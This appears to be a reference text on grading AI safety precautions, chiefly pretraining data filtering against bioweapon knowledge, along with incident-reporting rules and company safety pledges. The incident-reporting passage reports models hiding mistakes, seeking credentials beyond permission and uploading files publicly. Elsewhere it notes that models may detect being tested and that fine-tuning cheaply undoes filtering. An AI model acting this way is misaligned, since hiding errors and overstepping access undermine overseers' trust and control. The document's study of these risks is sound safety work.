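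Counting suicides among chatbot users would reveal little about whether chatbots contribute to them. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, so many teenagers who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots never contribute. The conversations are better evidence because they can show whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help or supplied dangerous information, although they cannot show whether the person would have survived without the chatbot.

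The harm is severe enough to justify restrictions before anyone has measured their effect, and users usually lose little when they can't talk to an invented character. But a ban is also an untested precaution, as was the advice to keep peanuts from infants. Some teenagers may lose a source of comfort or move to a less careful service, and companies could check whether this happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users, enough to compare different safeguards if the company followed up with those who agreed to it.

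### Loosening a rule

Revisions sometimes remove precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

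Anthropic's kind of reasoning is respectable, since the American vaccine committee also changed its advice when the alternatives changed. But that committee did not sell vaccines, while Anthropic would have lost business by keeping its pledge. Anthropic also had no trial of the pledge to cite, and its forecast of what rivals would do during a pause is hard to check. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's pause in August shows that it could still stop some work without the pledge, though that pause lasted only weeks and the company alone decided when to end it.

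### Who has to report an incident?

Fried and Sabin's article describes six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use or uploaded files to public sites. The earliest happened in October 2025, about 11 months before it became public. OpenAI said there was no industry-wide standard for what to disclose, and it set its own deadlines. Governments have also begun to impose deadlines.

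| Rule | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own procedure | Voluntary | 6 business days if a case is ready to disclose, 12 if it needs a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | A way to comply with the AI Act | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
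| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| US Senate bill S. 5601 | Introduced in September 2026, not law | 72 hours, for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, if an incident poses an acute national security risk |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have to be reported, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The voluntary US guidance of October 2026 is broader. The Vanguard USA reports that it covers significant actions that agents take without instruction and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt.

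Public databases provide some of the missing information. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor depend heavily on news coverage, so they miss incidents that companies keep private or that journalists don't consider newsworthy. They can show what kinds of harm have occurred, but not how often.

Aviation has better sources of information about incidents than AI does. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, and radar detects near misses that nobody reports. At OpenAI, any employee can flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leaders if managers overrule them, but the company decides whether to publish it. A company that searches hard and publishes everything will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. If companies also reported how many runs they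 monitored, outsiders could compare them more fairly and see whether the incident rate was falling.

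## How would these methods grade an AI precaution, and where do they not carry over?

Some developers remove texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data so that the model never learns information that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers have tested this precaution in controlled experiments, but nobody has measured whether it prevents attacks, so a panel would have to grade indirect evidence. The ratings and draft advice below are this reference's illustration, not a panel's.

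### Framing the question

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen each request and block the dangerous ones. Users of an open-weight model can run it without that screening and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts they choose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release.

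A panel might divide its question as follows:

- Population: highly capable language models whose developers intend to publish the weights
- Intervention: removing texts that offer specialised help with biological weapons before training starts
- Comparator: training on all the texts and adding safeguards afterwards, such as teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests
- Outcomes: effects on attacks, on what novices can do, on the model's knowledge and on cost

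Deaths and illness from deliberate attacks are "critical" outcomes, and so is whether the model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. The model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, before and after someone tampers with it, are only "important", because they are substitutes for those two outcomes. Loss of ordinary biology and medical knowledge is also "important", although a panel with many doctors might call it "critical". Nearly all the research measures "important" outcomes, so a panel that ranked outcomes after searching for evidence would be tempted to promote these to "critical".

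### What the filtering experiments found

In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8% to 9% of documents. In a weaker version, a small classifier model re-examined the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

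O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, whose questions are harmless but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

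The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens, or word fragments. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for far longer. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

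Later tests also found that filtering reduces what a model knows, but the size of the reduction varied. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so they removed a third of the knowledge the test could detect. Surprisingly, the model's score rose slightly when they added a second classifier that had looked more accurate on sample documents.

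In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual tokens from the training data worked better than removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model learned medicine about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the models a panel worries about are much larger than these.

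Filters can also remove knowledge that people need. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strict filter aimed at biology also removed some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. found no clear loss on standard science questions, but a model could answer those correctly and still be worse at helping a vaccine researcher.

### How hard is filtering to undo?

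In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about the 10,000 steps. They estimate that one such attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50 in rented computing if the attacker already had suitable texts. They also tested models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Filtering virus proteins out of the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks, but fine-tuning restored the lost ability for less than $80.

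O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attack used little computing, but they think the real obstacle is collecting good texts. They note that the makers of the dataset and test they used reported spending over $200,000. Both teams may be right about their own models, because most protein sequences are already public. For language models, filtering would then be a real obstacle to a lone novice but a small one to a funded group with its own experts.

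A stronger version of data filtering may be possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on filtered data while also actively suppressing medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge would take over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

### Do unfiltered models help novices?

Filtering can prevent harm only if an unfiltered model would have helped someone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

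Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval corresponds to a range from about 50 fewer successes with AI per 1,000 novices to about 107 more.

The trial gives fairly good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since more than 90% of each group failed. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI raised novices' small chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A reader who thought a doubling 50% likely beforehand should still think it about 40% likely. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so a reader who thought that 50% likely should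 now think it about 22% likely.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range again included no benefit. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

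The trial is indirect evidence for a panel writing now. It tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Newer models might give better instructions or catch more of a novice's mistakes. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, and no participant used a filtered model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a newer study, has a different weakness because nobody carried out the attack plans it assessed. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans with a model's help and 67 experts judged them. A version of the model with added safeguards no longer exceeded the study's danger thresholds. But written plans may not show what people can do in practice. In the laboratory trial, novices using language models struggled with the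 lab work even though models already outscored experts on some biology tests.

### Rating each outcome

In the filtering experiments, researchers chose which texts each model saw and kept most other things the same, so the evidence starts with a high rating here, as evidence from a randomised trial would.

| Outcome | Importance | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and illness from attacks | Critical | Very low | No study measures this, so the panel must reason from the other outcomes |
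| Novices' success at dangerous laboratory work | Critical | Very low | Hong and colleagues' trial loses two levels for imprecision and at least one for indirectness |
| Hazardous knowledge in the published model | Important | Moderate that filtering reduces it | One level lost for indirectness, because the models were small and the tests used quiz questions |
| Hazardous knowledge after tampering | Important | Low that filtering outlasts later safeguards | Two levels lost for indirectness, because the models were small and attackers may find better methods |
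| Loss of ordinary biology and medicine | Important | Low that the loss is small | One level lost for indirectness and one for inconsistency between filters |
| Cost of filtering | Important | Moderate that it is small | One level lost for indirectness, because large developers use different data and equipment |

The overall rating is therefore very low. More experiments on small models would not raise it, but a better laboratory trial could improve the second row. If a current model doubled novices' success from 6.6% to 13.2% and filtering brought it back down, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

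### From the ratings to advice

| Criterion | Illustrative judgement |
|---|---|
| Priority | High, because an attack could kill many people, although nobody knows how likely one is |
| Benefits | Possibly large against novices, probably small against funded groups |
| Harms | Probably small for most users, uncertain for biologists and doctors |
| Certainty | Very low |
| Resources | Little extra computing, plus staff to design and check the filter |
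| Equity | Researchers who rely on free models could lose the most |
| Acceptability | Probably good, since several developers already filter |
| Feasibility | Easy before training, but impossible to add to a finished model |

Very low certainty normally rules out a strong recommendation. The exception for life-threatening situations does not apply here, because the panel is not certain enough that the loss of medical knowledge would be tolerable. The exception for catastrophes would fit a recommendation not to publish certain models better than a recommendation to filter their training data, because a filtered model may still be dangerous.

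An insufficient-evidence statement would accurately describe what is known about attacks, but it would not help a developer, who has to choose the data before training begins. A good practice statement doesn't fit because someone could seriously recommend the opposite, for example for a model meant to help design vaccines. A weak recommendation fits best. If a working filter would do 99 times as much good as a useless one would do harm, filtering is worth suggesting whenever the chance that it works is above 1%.

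The panel could publish this:

> We suggest that developers remove texts offering specialised help with biological weapons from the training data of any highly capable language model whose weights they intend to publish (weak recommendation, very low certainty). They should keep ordinary biology and medicine in the data, use other safeguards too, and not treat filtering as proof that a model is safe to publish. This advice does not apply to models too weak to add anything to an internet search, or to research models that only vetted users can access. We will review it within 12 months, or sooner if one of the findings below appears.

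| Finding | Likely revision |
|---|---|
| Current models clearly raise novices' success in a laboratory trial | Consider a strong recommendation if the harms of filtering are small |
| A person with modest skills can undo the filtering of a large language model for under $1,000, including the cost of texts | Warn that filtering gives little protection, and review whether developers should publish such models |
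| Filtered models do clearly worse at legitimate biology or medicine | Narrow the filter |
| Active suppression holds up in large models | Suggest it alongside filtering |

### Other attempts to grade AI evidence

Researchers have adapted GRADE and built similar scales for AI, though for other purposes. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) applies GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating to research on how AI systems divide work between models. Its reviewers started performance comparisons at low certainty because researchers choose their own baselines, and every comparison finished at low or very low. Under that rule, the moderate ratings above would fall, but the overall rating would not change.

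*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades a company's whole safety policy, including whether there is empirical evidence that its measures would keep risks acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0 to judge how much doubt remains in a safety case. Either could help a panel decide whether to trust a company's argument, but a developer choosing its training data would still need a rating of a single precaution, outcome by outcome.

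### Systems change faster than reviews

Guideline panels on diabetes had a similar problem with glucose monitors. Medicine's best remedy is the living guideline, but even that would be hard to keep current for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the trial's results appeared six months after it ended.

Giving every new model a quick knowledge test, and repeating the laboratory trial only when scores rise sharply, could save a panel time but might mislead it. Knowledge tests had already overestimated how much the 2025 models would help novices, and newer models may detect that they are being tested.

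Developers can use living guidance to improve their next model, but they cannot recall an open-weight model they have already released. When new evidence counts against a drug, doctors can stop prescribing it. As Tse and colleagues point out, a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people using copies choose to adopt it. A panel should therefore ask for more evidence of safety before a developer releases an open-weight model than before it launches a service it can switch off.

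### Attackers adapt

Viruses also escape precautions. Omicron escaped the covid-19 antibody drugs, and laboratory tests were enough to justify dropping them. Similar tests could justify revising this advice if researchers found a way to undo filtering with few resources. Unlike a virus, however, an attacker can read O'Brien and colleagues' paper and choose a method they did not try. They acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined opponent could achieve.

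A closer precedent comes from engineering, where testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. Researchers could rate filtered models by the money, texts and skill needed to undo the filter, starting with Maiwald and colleagues' estimates.

The comparison with safes fails in one respect, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while one person who restores a model's dangerous knowledge can share the altered copy with everyone. The rating should therefore reflect the most capable attacker who might share a copy, even if most attackers are novices.

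### Developers study their own products

Medicine has long experience with this problem, and its remedies carry over fairly well. Under the ILCOR conflict-of-interest rules that Morley and colleagues describe, members declare commercial ties and intellectual ones, such as having written a key study, and do not vote on questions where they have a conflict. ILCOR also expects reviewers to register each systematic review publicly before extracting any data, which makes it harder to change the question to fit the findings.

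Hong and colleagues' trial shows that AI research can follow such rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the researchers registered it in advance, the people who judged the results did not know which group each result came from, and the funders had no authority over the design.

Developers' own tests are harder to check. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for testing misuse risks are immature, partly because developers often do not explain how they ran their tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from an open-weight model's data. Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Reviewers discovered the unpublished antidepressant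 trials because the FDA had a record of them. A panel cannot know which AI tests are missing unless someone keeps a similar register.

Excluding experts with conflicts may also leave too few to form a panel. Stephen Casper helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, advised on Tse and colleagues' framework and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Under ILCOR's rules he would have to declare an intellectual conflict, which is no criticism of him. A panel could let such experts explain the evidence while others rate it, and could recruit voting members from medicine and statistics.

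### Nobody can count the users

The choking devices have the same gap, and aviation used radar to solve a version of it. A company that runs its own model can do something similar by counting requests and checking a sample of them for signs of misuse.

This remedy does not work for open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, developers cannot observe what people do with published weights or trace misuse back to its source. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download may serve thousands of people or none. A panel can learn from trials how much a model helps each user, but it has to guess how many users want to cause harm.

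### A catastrophe may leave no cases

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for a series of meltdowns to learn how likely one is, so they list the sequences of failures that could cause one, use operating records to estimate how often each pump or valve fails, and combine the figures. A panel could break a biological attack into steps in the same way and use Hong and colleagues' records of how far novices progressed to inform its estimates for some of them.

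The method gives a much less useful answer here because people choose whether to attack and change their plans when a step fails. Suppose experts think that between one person a decade and ten people a year would seriously attempt an attack with a model's help, each with a chance of success between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The expected rate of successful attacks then ranges from one every million years to one every ten years. A filter that halved the chance of success might prevent one successful attack every 20 years or make no practical difference.

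Breaking the problem into steps can still show a panel where research would help. Better laboratory trials could narrow the estimate of an attacker's chance of success, but trials with novices can't measure how many people want to attack.
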